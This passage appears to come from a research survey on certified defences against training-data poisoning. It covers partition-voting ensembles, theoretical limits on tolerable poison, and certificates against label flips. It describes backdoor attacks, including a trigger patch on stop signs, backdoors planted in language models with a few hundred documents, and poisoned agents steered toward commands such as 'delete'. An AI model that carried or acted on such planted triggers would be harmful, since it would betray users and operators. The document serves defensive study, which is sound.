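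### Why partition voting would be nearly the best defence

If the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Suppose the defender takes the most data-efficient learner and gives each model s samples, so that there are m = N/s groups. If a model trained on s samples gives the right label more often than any wrong one by a margin of, say, 48 percentage points, then the right label leads the vote by about 0.48m. The certificate is half the lead:

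t ≈ (margin/2) × N/s.

With 50,000 images and an s of 1,000, that comes to 50 models and a certificate of 12, as in the earlier vote over a stop sign. If the conjecture holds, no defence can do better than a constant times N/s, so only the constant can be improved. Wang and colleagues extend the argument to Finite Aggregation, the version with overlapping subsets, which under the conjecture can also improve only the constant.

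Data utilisation u in this scheme is s/N, so the number of tolerable attackers is roughly proportional to 1/u. Qiao and colleagues found the same relationship for disjoint groups, but the explanation here is different. A defender who gives each model more than s samples loses votes in exchange for data that the models don't need.

Strengthening the defence would then require a learner that needs less data, and in the same paper, just augmenting the training images improves the certificates considerably. By the same reasoning, any defence that clearly beats partition voting must contain a more data-efficient learner. Wang and colleagues tested this on the nearest-neighbour defences of Jia, Cao and Gong, which had tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR-10 where low clean accuracy was acceptable. Those defences compare images by the directions of their edges instead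 of learning features from scratch. When each model in the partition used the same comparison, and abstained if it had no similar training image, the vote became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defences, so their advantage had come from the learner.

Ordinary training is far less robust than the conjectured limit allows. That limit, N/s, grows with the training set, but Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents regardless of how much clean text the training set contained.

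### Noise-free labels and the VC dimension

A theorem supports much of this view when the labels have no noise. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who can replace t of the N samples and knows which test input he wants the learner to misclassify. The learner does not know which input is the target, but it knows a class of possible rules, one of which makes no mistakes (the realisable setting).

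The result depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its rules are. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning two labels to them, some rule in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, d is 1 for rules of the form "a sign is large if it is wider than some cutoff", because they can give a single sign either label but cannot label a narrow sign large and a wider one small. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, d is 3, because they can shatter some sets of three points but no set of four.

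Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is on the order of

d × t/N,

the VC dimension times the poisoned fraction. One theorem supplies a learner that achieves this for every noise-free distribution. Another shows that for every class, apart from some trivial ones, there is a distribution on which no learner does better by more than a constant factor, at least until the error reaches 1%.

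A partition vote achieves the bound. It splits the data into about 7t groups, trains a model on each, and takes the majority vote. The t replaced samples reach at most a seventh of the groups, so for the vote to be wrong, wrong votes from models trained on clean groups must make up at least 5/14 of the total. If these models err on a share e of inputs on average, that many of them can be wrong together on at most a share 2.8e of inputs. With noise-free labels, e can be as low as about d divided by the group size, N/(7t), so the overall error is on the order of dt/N.

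Instance memorisation, a special case of this problem, shows why no learner can do much better. Suppose one input is very common and d − 1 others are rare, each with a probability of about t/N, and the hypothesis class allows any labels for them. Each rare input then appears about t times in the training set. An attacker who knows which one will come up in the test can replace all its copies, leaving the learner to guess its label. The rare inputs together make up about dt/N of all tests.

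The theorem can be compared with N/s at a fixed target error ε. On the hardest noise-free distribution, a learner needs on the order of d/ε clean samples to reach that error, so s is about d/ε. With poisoned data, the error stays at ε as long as the number of poisoned samples, t, is below the order of εN/d, which is N/s. If d is 10, N is 100,000 and ε is 1%, then s is on the order of 1,000 and the learner can tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned samples.

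For noise-free labels, then, the limit is real and applies to defences that train one model on all the data as well as to those that vote. The theorem is still weaker than the conjecture, because it concerns the hardest distribution for a class of rules, while the conjecture applies to every task and every input, including easy ones. The constants in the bounds are also loose. Hanneke and colleagues describe the gap between their upper and lower bounds as large and list closing it as an open problem.

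### A test with noisy labels

In all the cases firmly proved so far, labels are always right, so one relevant sample can determine the correct label. The conjecture also covers noisy labels, since it defines y₀ as the most likely label rather than the only one. The elementary calculation below tests the noisy case and is not from Wang and colleagues' paper.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 labels for the same image, only two labels are possible, and each of the 10,000 is correct with probability 55%. Taking the majority over all the data is a plausible way for a learner to find the correct label, because it treats the two possible labels alike. About 5,500 of the labels will be correct and 4,500 wrong, so an attacker has to insert about 1,000 wrong labels to produce a tie.

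A majority of 100 clean labels is right about 84% of the time, counting a tie as half right. If the target is 84%, s is therefore about 100, and N/s is also 100. The plain majority withstands ten times as many insertions.

The factor of ten grows as the labels get noisier, so it can't be just the unspecified constant. If only 51% of labels are correct, a majority vote needs about 2,500 of them to be right 84% of the time. With 250,000 labels, N/s is still 100, but the majority over the whole set now withstands about 5,000 insertions, which is 50 times as many. Let δ be the gap between the shares of correct and wrong labels, which is also the total variation distance between a world in which one label is right and a world in which the other is. After s samples, the correct label leads by about δs and random fluctuations are about √s, so the lead stands out only when s reaches the order of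 1/δ². An attacker, however, has to cancel the lead over the whole training set, which takes on the order of δN samples. This is 1/δ times N/s, and 1/δ grows without bound as δ shrinks, so N/s is not an upper limit on what a defence can tolerate when labels are noisy.

Partition voting gives different results depending on the size of the groups:

| Labels per group | Groups | Groups with the right majority | Changes certified |
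|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 55% | about 500 |
| 25 | 400 | 69% | about 77 |
| 100 | 100 | 84% | about 34 |
| 1,000 | 10 | nearly all | about 5 |

Groups of 100, the size that the conjecture would recommend, lose more than nine-tenths of the available robustness. Groups of one recover all of it, because the vote is then the plain majority. (The certificate is 500 rather than 1,000 because it assumes that each change can flip a vote, as relabelling does, whereas an insertion only adds one.) Partition voting can therefore match any defence in this example, but only with models that are barely better than chance. This works because learning in the example is only counting, whereas an image classifier trained on a single photograph would be useless.

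Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) treat the calculation more generally in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, which studies how many samples it takes to tell two known distributions apart when some of the data may be corrupt. With clean data the number is on the order of 1/H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all possible outcomes of the squared difference between the square roots of the outcome's two probabilities. H² lies between δ² and 2δ, so s can be anywhere from about 1/δ to about 1/δ².

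The size of s depends on the kind of evidence. If some outcome occurs under one distribution and never under the other, as in bijection uncovering, seeing it once is enough to tell them apart, and s is near 1/δ. If every outcome is only slightly more or less likely under one than the other, as with the 55% labels, s is near 1/δ².

The tolerable amount of poison does not vary in this way. Vallinayagam and colleagues include a proof that, with on the order of 1/δ² samples, a test can still work when up to a share δ/4 of the data is corrupted, whether the attacker adds samples, removes them or does both. Wang and colleagues' own theorem shows that replacing a share δ always defeats the test. With enough data, the number of poisoned samples needed to defeat a test between two distributions is therefore on the order of δN. In terms of s, this number lies between N/s and N/√s.

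The same reasoning weakens the proof for the Gaussian case. When x₀ is almost equally far from two centres, Δ is small and H² is on the order of Δ². The learner then needs at least on the order of k/Δ² samples, many more than the k/Δ in the published proof. Wang and colleagues' attack still needs ΔN/k poisoned samples, which is far above N/s, so their argument does not establish the conjecture for inputs close to a boundary between classes.

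### When the learner does not know how noisy the labels are

The N/s limit applies again when the learner must handle any amount of noise. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) settled a question about noisy labels that Hanneke and colleagues had left open. They proved that the smallest achievable excess error, the amount by which a learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in its class, is on the order of √(d × t/N), up to logarithmic factors. Without poison, the excess error after s samples is on the order of √(d/s) in the hardest case. Setting both equal to ε gives an s of about d/ε² and a t of about ε²N/d, so t is about N/s.

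Their simplest example, the poisoned coin, shows how this is consistent with the majority vote that withstood 1,000 insertions. A learner sees N tosses of a coin and has to predict one more. The attacker knows the result of that toss and can alter t of the others. If the coin is nearly fair, the attacker can make most of the tosses show the wrong side, so a learner that predicts the majority result fails almost every time, whereas random guessing would be right half the time. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that every deterministic learner has this weakness, in that an attacker can make it err about twice as often as the best rule on some distribution.

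To defend against an attacker who can alter t of the N tosses, the learner draws about N/t tosses at random and takes their majority. The sample contains only about one altered toss on average, and one toss seldom decides a majority, so the attacker can change the probability of a prediction but can no longer determine it. However, the learner ignores most of its data. With 10,000 tosses and 100 alterations, it would use about 100 tosses, and for a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, it would predict heads only about 84% of the time. A majority over all the tosses would predict heads nearly always, even after the attack.

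The N/s limit did not apply to the 10,000 labels because one side led by more than the attacker's budget. A defender who can rely on such a lead should use all the data. Otherwise, the defender has to give up accuracy on clear cases to protect close ones.

### Attackers with fewer powers

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, accept the proofs for bijection uncovering and instance memorisation, but argue that the conjecture may overstate the power of an attacker who can only add samples and wants to lower overall accuracy. The conjecture allows a separate set of poison for each test input, but an indiscriminate attacker has to use the same set against all of them, and poison that harms one input may have no effect on another.

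They support this with a comparison on CIFAR-10. An improved version of Deep Partition Aggregation with 500 groups certifies none of the test images against 250 poisoned samples, 0.5% of the data. The best indiscriminate attack they cite poisons 3% of the data and reduces an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because 250 samples can reach half of the 500 models, and the certificate would then fail for almost any dataset. The objection is also weaker for backdoors, because one trigger works on every input that carries it, so the same poison can spoil many predictions. The point about insertion still applies to backdoors, since someone who posts web pages can add to a training set but usually cannot delete what others have written.

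Suya and colleagues also found that the damage depends on what the attacker may insert, which s does not measure. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and allowed poisoned images whose pixel values went beyond the normal range. Tripling the range doubled the increase in error, from 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points, while the clean images, and therefore s, stayed the same. Such images would be invalid in practice, and the classifier was a standard one rather than the best defence, but the experiment shows that two attackers with the same budget can do different amounts of damage on the same task.

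Their most practical objection is that s is usually unknown. Training existing models on smaller and smaller datasets shows only how much data those models need. The best possible learner might need far less, which would make N/s higher than any current estimate. A defender can use the conjecture to see how much a better learner would help, but not to calculate how much poison a real image classifier could withstand.

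## The view that overlap and better voting can improve the exchange

Even if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is right, partition voting could still improve by a constant factor. Several groups of researchers have tried to achieve this without giving any model more data. Some train extra models on overlapping subsets, and others get more information out of the votes. On CIFAR-10, the well-supported gains are a few percentage points of certified accuracy, and the methods require anywhere from the same amount of training to 32 times as much.

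### Spreading each group over several models

Finite Aggregation, the overlapping version of Deep Partition Aggregation by Wang and colleagues, has three steps.

1. **Split.** A hash function sorts the training samples into m small groups, using the remainder of the pixel sum as before.
2. **Spread.** Each group goes to d of the m models, where d is now simply a number that the defender picks. A fixed list of d offsets determines which models. If the offsets are 0, 3 and 7, group 5 goes to models 5, 8 and 12, and numbers beyond the last model wrap round to the first. Every model therefore receives exactly d groups.
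3. **Vote.** The models vote on each input as before.

Data utilisation u is d/m, where each model learns from d of the m groups. If u stays at 1/50 and d is 32, there are 1,600 groups and 1,600 models. On CIFAR-10, each group then holds about 31 images, so each model learns from about 1,000 images, the same as with 50 disjoint groups.

With overlap, a poisoned sample reaches 32 models instead of one, but there are also 32 times as many votes, so it still reaches a fiftieth of them. Overlap reduces the harm the attacker can do with that fiftieth. With disjoint groups, the attacker can pick groups whose only model votes for the right label, so every poisoned sample moves a vote from the winner to the rival. When a group feeds 32 models, some of those models will usually have been wrong already, and corrupting them gains the attacker less.

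### The certificate and a small example

As before, let the winning class have a votes and a rival b. Spoiling a model closes the gap by up to two votes if it voted for the winner, one if it voted for a third class and none if it already voted for the rival. Adding up these amounts over the d models that learn from a group gives that group's power. The attacker does best to put t poisoned samples into the t most powerful groups, so the prediction is safe as long as

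(sum of the t largest powers) ≤ a − b − e,

where e is the same correction for ties as before, and the condition must again hold for every rival. When d is 1 and the winner has at least t votes, the t largest powers are all 2, which gives the certificate for disjoint groups.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat. Six models trained on disjoint groups cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned sample can switch a vote from "cat" to "dog" and produce a 2–2 tie, so the certificate is 0 if "dog" wins ties.

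Suppose the defender doubles the number of models to 12, sends each group to two neighbouring models, and keeps the proportions of the votes the same. "Cat" has six votes and the other classes have two each, so "cat" leads "dog" by four. If the "cat" models alternate with the rest, no group reaches two of them. The most powerful groups reach one "cat" model and one "deer" or "bird" model, so their power is 2 + 1 = 3. One poisoned sample leaves "cat" ahead of "dog" by at least one vote, and the certificate rises to 1. Each model still learns from a sixth of the data, but the defender has to train twice as many models.

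If the 12 models had all voted for "cat", overlap would have added nothing. In a unanimous vote every group has power 2d and the gap is m, so the condition becomes 2dt ≤ m, or

t ≤ m/(2d) = 1/(2u).

When u is 1/50, this is 25, the same as for 50 disjoint groups, however large d is. By this formula, the whole gain therefore comes from disagreement among the models. The formula is slightly pessimistic because it counts a model twice if poison reaches it through two groups. The general certificate in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* also allows duplicated data, but it deducts two votes for every model reached, regardless of how that model voted. Under that rule, training d times as many models on d copies of the data brings no gain.

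### Gains and costs on images

With each model trained on a fiftieth of CIFAR-10 and d set to 32, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy against ten poisoned samples from 46.44% to 50.31%. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 70.15% to 70.44%, and the average accuracy of a single model stayed at about 56%. The method required 1,600 models instead of 50. Smaller values of d required fewer models but gave smaller gains, only 0.18 percentage points with 250 models.

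On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes, giving each model a hundredth of the data and setting d to 32 raised certified accuracy against 15 poisoned samples from 30.19% to 34.96%. But with a fiftieth of the data per model and d at 8, certified accuracy against 15 samples fell from 64.14% to 63.33%.

The pattern of the gains fits the explanation that they depend on disagreement among the models. Against 20 poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, the improvement at d = 32 was only 0.57 points. With 50 disjoint groups, a certificate of 20 requires a gap of at least 40 votes, so there is little disagreement to exploit on the images that qualify. Wang and colleagues also applied the old and new formulas to the same sets of models. When each model was trained on 1/50 of CIFAR-10, the new formula gave a larger certificate for 38% of test images. When each was trained on only 1/250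 and was right about 35% of the time, it did so for 50%, even though d was half as large.

### Random subsets and estimated votes

Bagging, the older method of training models on random subsets, leaves the overlaps to chance. In the defence by Jia and colleagues, each model learns from r samples drawn at random from all n, with replacement, so the same sample can come up more than once. Their certificate imagines a model for every possible draw. If an attacker alters t samples, the share of draws that include at least one of them is

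q = 1 − (1 − t/n)^r.

In the MNIST experiment with 100 altered images, n was 60,000 and r was 100, so about 85% of draws contained no altered images. At worst, the attack switches the vote of every model trained on an altered image from the winner to the rival. If those models are a share q of the total, the winner's share of the vote falls by q and the rival's rises by q, so the prediction is safe if the winner led by more than 2q.

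In theory, random subsets are much better than a partition. For CIFAR-10 with 500 images per model and ten altered images, random subsets give a q of 9.5%, so the gap has to exceed 19 percentage points. A partition into 100 groups also gives each model about 500 images, but each alteration counts as two changes, so ten alterations can affect 20 groups and the gap has to be 40 points.

But nobody can train a model for each of the 50,000^500 possible draws, so Jia and colleagues train 1,000 and use their votes to estimate how the full set would vote. They allow a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set is wrong, which with 10,000 test images leaves a chance of one in ten million for each. Such strict confidence requires a wide margin of error. If half of the 1,000 models vote for the winner and a fifth for the runner-up, the observed gap is 30 points, but the defender can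 rely on only about 14, which is too little to certify the image against ten alterations.

The margin of error helps explain why random subsets have done worse in practice. According to Wang and colleagues, disjoint groups certify more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten poisoned samples and about 34% against 20, while random subsets certify less than 40% and less than 25%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to random subsets, whose figures count an altered image as one poisoned sample instead of two. The 0.1% also applies to a test set of fixed size, so a service that keeps receiving new images has a growing chance of having issued a false certificate.

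Finite Aggregation approaches bagging as d grows, because each sample lands in a larger and more random-looking collection of subsets. But it counts the votes of models that have actually been trained, so its certificates are never wrong by chance. Its certificates also use the votes of the models that share a group, whereas the bagging certificate uses only the overall vote shares.

### Limiting the reach of any one sample

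Drawing a fixed list of random subsets and counting the models' votes exactly avoids the polling error but works badly, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*. With 50 random subsets of 1,000 images each, a CIFAR-10 image appears in one subset on average, but by chance about two dozen of the 50,000 images appear in six or more. An attacker who picks a handful of these can reach over half of the models. In their experiment, such an ensemble had zero certified accuracy against an attacker allowed five changes.

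Their remedy, hash bagging, replaces the random draw with hash functions. One function divides the data into 1/u disjoint groups, each of which trains one model. If the defender wants more models, a second function divides the same data differently, and so on. Each sample therefore helps train at most one model per hash function. Hash bagging requires no extra training, and the ensembles were about as accurate as those built on random subsets. With 50 models each trained on 2% of the data, a single function is enough and hash bagging is an ordinary partition. It certified 58.64% of CIFAR-10 test images against five changes and 47.05% against ten.

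Chen and colleagues found that robustness was highest when the subsets did not overlap, which seems to contradict the results for Finite Aggregation. This is partly because of how hash bagging adds models. Suppose each model sees 1% of the data and the defender wants 150 models. The defender uses all 100 groups from the first hash function but only 50 of the 100 from the second. An attacker can choose poisoned samples that fall in a used group under both functions, so each sample affects two of 150 votes instead of one of 100. Finite Aggregation avoids this weakness because it spreads every group over the same share of the models. Overlap can therefore help or harm robustness, depending on how evenly the defender arranges it.

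### One set of poison against many images

Certified accuracy assumes the attacker can choose new poison for every test image. Suppose there are two test images, and the attacker can change the prediction on either but not on both. Neither image gets a certificate, so certified accuracy is 0%, although at least one prediction will always be right. A collective certificate would give 50%.

To calculate this for a whole test set, Chen and colleagues write the attack as an integer program. Each model has a variable that is 1 if the attacker spoils it and 0 if not. The budget limits how many models the attacker can spoil under each hash function, and the solution is the choice that changes the most predictions. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so they divide the test images into batches, solve each batch separately and add up the changed predictions. The total still gives a valid guarantee, but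 a cautious one, because it lets the attacker choose different models for each batch.

On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, this raised the share of predictions guaranteed correct after ten changes from 47.05% to 51.13%. That is about the same gain as Finite Aggregation achieved with 1,600 models, and it required no new training. The solver had two seconds per image, or at most five and a half hours for the 10,000 test images. However, the guarantee is weaker for any one user because it gives the number of predictions that will be right without identifying them.

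Collective certificates suit backdoors well because an attacker who wants a yellow square to work on many stop signs must use one set of poison for all of them. The defender can run the program on a collection of signs marked with the square. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* adapts the method to conversations, where the attacker succeeds only if the planted behaviour persists over several turns.

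### A second round between the top two classes

Each classifier gives every class a score and votes for the class with the highest. A majority vote counts only these first choices, so it ignores how a model scored the leading classes if its first choice is not among them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses some of this information by holding two rounds. In the first, the models vote as usual, and the two classes with the most votes advance. In the second, every model votes for whichever of those two it scored higher.

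The 50 traffic-sign models gave 34 votes to "stop", 10 to "speed limit" and 6 to "warning". With ties going to "stop", the ordinary certificate was 12. If five of the six "warning" models score "stop" above "speed limit", the second round ends 39 to 11. An attacker who changes 14 models can then only force a tie, which "stop" wins.

The certificate also has to rule out indirect attacks. The attacker could eliminate "stop" in the first round by raising both other classes above it, which would take 18 models here. Alternatively, the attacker could help "warning" overtake "speed limit" in the first round and then beat "stop" in the second. If eight of the ten "speed limit" models prefer "stop" to "warning", "stop" would win that contest 42 to 8, so this takes even more models than the direct attack. Rezaei and colleagues calculate how much poisoning each route requires, and the smallest amount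 sets the certificate.

With 50 disjoint groups on CIFAR-10, the second round raised certified accuracy against ten poisoned samples from 46.44% to 49.09% without extra training. Clean accuracy fell slightly, because the second round also counts votes from models with low confidence on the image. Against larger attacks, the second round alone did at least as well as overlap. When each model had 1/250 of the data, certified accuracy against 40 poisoned samples was 18.99% with a plain vote, 21.99% with Finite Aggregation at d = 16 and 23.16% with disjoint groups and a second round. On one graphics card, training took about 47 hours for Finite Aggregation and about three hours for the disjoint groups.

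Counting votes more carefully can help even more with generated text, because many different words are harmless. Suppose 40 models choose the next word of a reply, and 20 vote for "transfer", 18 for "send" and 2 for "delete". A single poisoned sample can bring "send" level with "transfer". But an attacker who wants "delete" to win has to spoil 12 models, taking votes from both leaders, so that "delete" has 14 votes and the others have 13 each. Targeted Partition Aggregation, the method proposed in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, calculates this larger number of models for a given harmful word or phrase. It produced guarantees for commands that an AI agent sends to other software, against changes to as much as 0.5% of the training set. In tests with real backdoors, splitting the data and voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below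 6%. The main drawback is delay during use, because every model in the ensemble has to process each new word. Fine-tuning only part of each model shortened the delay but weakened the guarantees.

### Whether overlap is the best use of extra models

Instead of overlapping the groups, a defender able to do 16 or 32 times as much training could keep them disjoint, train several networks on each group from different random starting points, and average their scores before the vote. An anonymous reviewer suggested this to Rezaei and colleagues. The table compares the options when each network trains on a fiftieth of CIFAR-10.

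| Arrangement | Networks trained | 10 poisoned, one round | 10 poisoned, two rounds | 20 poisoned, one round | 20 poisoned, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint groups | 50 | 46.44% | 49.09% | 19.36% | 21.30% |
| Overlapping, d = 16 | 800 | 48.85% | 51.18% | 19.90% | 22.08% |
| Overlapping, d = 32 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 52.55% | 19.93% | 21.97% |
| Disjoint, 16 networks per group | 800 | 50.94% | 52.71% | 25.97% | 27.47% |

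Training 16 networks on each disjoint group did better than spreading each group over 16 models, and slightly better than spreading it over 32. Averaging the networks in a group makes each vote more reliable, which widens the gap on every image, including those where the vote is nearly unanimous and overlap is useless. But with 1/250 of the data per network and 16 times the training, overlap did better, certifying 46.52% against ten poisoned samples, compared with 45.45% for averaging.

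Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, but the largest come from a single setting, CIFAR-10 with 50 groups and 32 networks per group. In that setting, doubling the networks per group from 16 to 32 raised certified accuracy against 20 poisoned samples from 25.97% to 46.95% in a one-round vote. In every other setting where they doubled the number of networks, the change was less than one point. Nothing in the method suggests why the extra networks would help so much only here, so the results with 16 are a safer guide.

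### The data each model sees

These methods give the defender modestly more robustness for the same data utilisation. When each model trains on a fiftieth of CIFAR-10, Finite Aggregation certifies half of the test images against ten insertions or deletions instead of nine, but it requires training 32 times as many models and running them all on every input. If the number of tolerable attackers is roughly inversely proportional to data utilisation, u, the defender could instead keep the original robustness and give each model about a tenth more data.

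The choice of u still determines how accurate the ensemble is on clean data. When Wang and colleagues trained each model on 1/50 of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about 70% for every value of d they tried, and with 1/250 it was about 56%. Overlap does not recover those 14 points, because every model in the second ensemble still learns from about 200 images. Even without overlap, dividing the data more finely means training more models, which *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) identifies as a limit on how far the approach can scale.

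*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* presents a recent method for giving each model more to learn from. It applies to networks of linked items, only some of which have labels. On one dataset with seven classes, dividing the labels into 281 groups leaves an average of four per group, so most models have no examples of some classes. The method adds pseudo-labels, which are guesses that the defender treats as real labels. Some come from passing each known label along the links to neighbouring items. Others come from training a model on the group and keeping its most confident predictions. The defender generates pseudo-labels separately for each group, so a poisoned label can corrupt only those in its own group, and the usual certificate still applies. This works because every model can use the links and the unlabelled items. When the attacker can also poison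 the links, the defender has to divide those up as well.

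## The view that the limit comes from assuming one bad sample ruins a model

Overlapping subsets and run-off votes improve ensembles, but their certificates still assume that a single poisoned sample can flip the vote of any model trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, by Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, challenges this assumption. A black-box certificate uses only the models' votes, so it must assume the worst about every model. A white-box certificate uses each model's inner workings to calculate how many poisoned samples that model can withstand. If the models can withstand more than one, the defender needs fewer subsets, so each model can learn from more of the data.

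Suppose an attacker can flip 100 training labels. A black-box certificate requires at least 201 groups, each with about 0.5% of the data. If changing any one model's vote takes 20 flips, the attacker can change at most five votes. Eleven groups are then enough, and each model learns from about 9.1% of the data.

### The attacker's cheapest way to change the vote

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, EnsembleCert, first finds the smallest number of label flips in each model's group that would make the model vote for each class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that would give the ensemble a different winner with the fewest total flips. The certificate is one flip less than that total.

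In this example, three models classify a stop sign. The last three columns give the number of flips needed to produce each vote.

| Model | Vote now | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | "Warning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| B | Stop | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| C | Speed limit | 5 | 0 | 10 |

"Stop" wins by two votes to one, and it also wins ties. The black-box certificate is 0, because a single flip might move A or B to "speed limit". If the defender knows how many flips each vote change requires, the certificate can use the fact that this move takes at least eight. The attacker can instead move both A and B to "warning" with 2 + 4 = 6 flips, and "warning" then wins with two votes. Moving only A to "warning" would produce a three-way tie that "stop" wins, and every other successful attack takes more than six flips. The certificate is therefore 5. Considering only the runner-up, "speed limit",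 would give 7, which is too high.

With many models, the defender cannot try every combination of votes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find, for each rival class, the least poisoning that would let it overtake the original winner. The defender can ignore the case where a third class ends up ahead of both, because the same flipped votes would then count as a successful attack in favour of that class.

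This leaves a knapsack problem, in which the attacker picks at most one change per model and tries to close the gap with the fewest flips. As before, moving a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two, and any other useful move closes it by one. A standard algorithm solves this in time proportional to the square of the number of models. On CIFAR-10, certifying one image took about five seconds with 50 groups and just under two minutes with 500.

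### How a very wide network adds up its labels

The harder step is finding out how many flips a neural network withstands. Retraining it for every possible set of flips is infeasible, and an earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training samples. ScaLabelCert, the second method in the paper, avoids these problems by working with networks with infinitely wide layers.

Training a network on one image changes its weights, and so its output on other images. In an ordinary network this influence shifts during training, but in a very wide one it stays almost constant, because each weight needs to change very little for the network to fit the data. The influence then acts as a fixed measure of similarity between two images, called the neural tangent kernel. Two images are similar in this sense if small changes to the weights affect the network's output on both in the same way.

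The trained network then behaves like a kernel method, an older type of learner that classifies a new input by comparing it with the training samples. Which kernel method it behaves like depends on how training penalises errors. A soft-margin loss gives a support vector machine, and squared error gives kernel regression.

A support vector machine gives each training sample a weight, up to a cap called C. These weights normally depend on the labels, so one flip can alter all of them. ScaLabelCert sets C so low that every sample reaches the cap, whatever the labels are. All the weights are then equal. With two classes, the prediction is simply the sign of

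y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ,

where Qᵢ is the similarity between training image i and the test image, and yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. In kernel regression the weights differ from sample to sample, but they do not depend on the labels either, so the same reasoning applies.

The best attack is now easy to find, because flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Suppose six training images contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 towards "stop", for a total of 14. The attacker first flips the label with the largest contribution, which lowers the total to 4, then the second largest, which lowers it to −4. Two flips change the prediction and no single flip can, so the certificate is exactly 1.

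A similar procedure gives an exact certificate for a single model with many classes. EnsembleCert also requires knowing how much poisoning it takes to steer a model to a particular class, which is NP-hard to calculate exactly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds instead, and the resulting bounds on the ensemble's certificate mostly coincide in their experiments.

### Results with few groups and many

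The table gives the median number of label flips that EnsembleCert certified for correctly classified test images, using strongly regularised kernel regression.

| Dataset | Groups | Labels per model | Median flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 5,000 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 82 |

A black-box certificate for ten groups cannot exceed 5. If all ten models agree on an image, the attacker has to change five or six votes, so a certificate of 219 means changing each vote takes around 40 flips.

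The trend depends on regularisation, a penalty in training that stops a model from following individual labels too closely. With a weak penalty (0.01 on the paper's scale), the certificates on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to the number of groups. The trend reversed at a penalty somewhere between 1 and 5, and the CIFAR-10 figures in the table come from a penalty of 100. The turning point was lower on MNIST, where the penalty of 0.1 used for the table was already strong enough to reverse the trend. A weakly regularised model can change its answer after a few label flips even when it has thousands of labels, so the black-box assumption is nearly true and extra groups help. With strong regularisation, a model changes its answer only after many flips, but dividing the data into small groups removes that resistance.

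Support vector machines with a low cap fell in between. On CIFAR-10 the number of groups made little difference until the groups were so small that one flip really could change a model's vote. On MNIST the median dropped sharply at first and then levelled off.

In several settings, single models trained on all the data did better than ensembles of the same type. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, a single kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of label flips where the certified accuracy of its best ensemble was zero. On CIFAR-10, a single support vector machine certified some images against 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels.

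These comparisons keep the type of model fixed, and the highest certificates against label flips on CIFAR-10 and MNIST still come from dividing the labels finely. Levine and Feizi had tested a version of Deep Partition Aggregation for attackers who change only labels, which learns visual features from all the images without their labels and divides only the labels among the models. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, it certified a median of 392 flips with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. With 1,200 groups on MNIST, the median was 485. Both medians are above EnsembleCert's 219 and 356, even though Levine and Feizi's include misclassified images.

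The gap on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the models rather than the features, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues reused Levine and Feizi's feature extractor. With 1,000 groups in both cases, the strongly regularised models reached only 173. Regularisation made each vote harder to change, but the votes were more divided.

Dividing the data into many small groups also worked very well on the 1s and 7s. A specialised version of Levine and Feizi's ensemble certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The number of flips a vote can certify against cannot exceed half the number of models, so this result required nearly one model per label, the same arrangement that worked best in the earlier example with 10,000 noisy labels. EnsembleCert shows that a defender with robust models can use few groups, but not that few groups give the strongest defence.

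### What an attacker with a trigger can do

The certificates from EnsembleCert and ScaLabelCert cover an attacker who changes only labels. Gu and colleagues' attacker also pasted a yellow square onto the training photographs, which breaks two of the method's assumptions.

- **Only the labels change.** The greedy calculation treats the similarities between images as fixed. Adding the square to a training photograph makes it more similar to any test image that carries the square, so a poisoned photograph can have far more influence than the calculation allows.
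- **The image features are trustworthy.** The feature extractor learns from every training image before the defender divides the labels. A poisoned image can therefore affect all the models at once, and the division into groups no longer contains the damage.

A certificate of 219 label flips therefore does not guarantee protection against an ordinary backdoor. Such certificates depend heavily on trusting the images. In Levine and Feizi's results, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 fell from 392 to nine when the attacker could insert and delete whole images.

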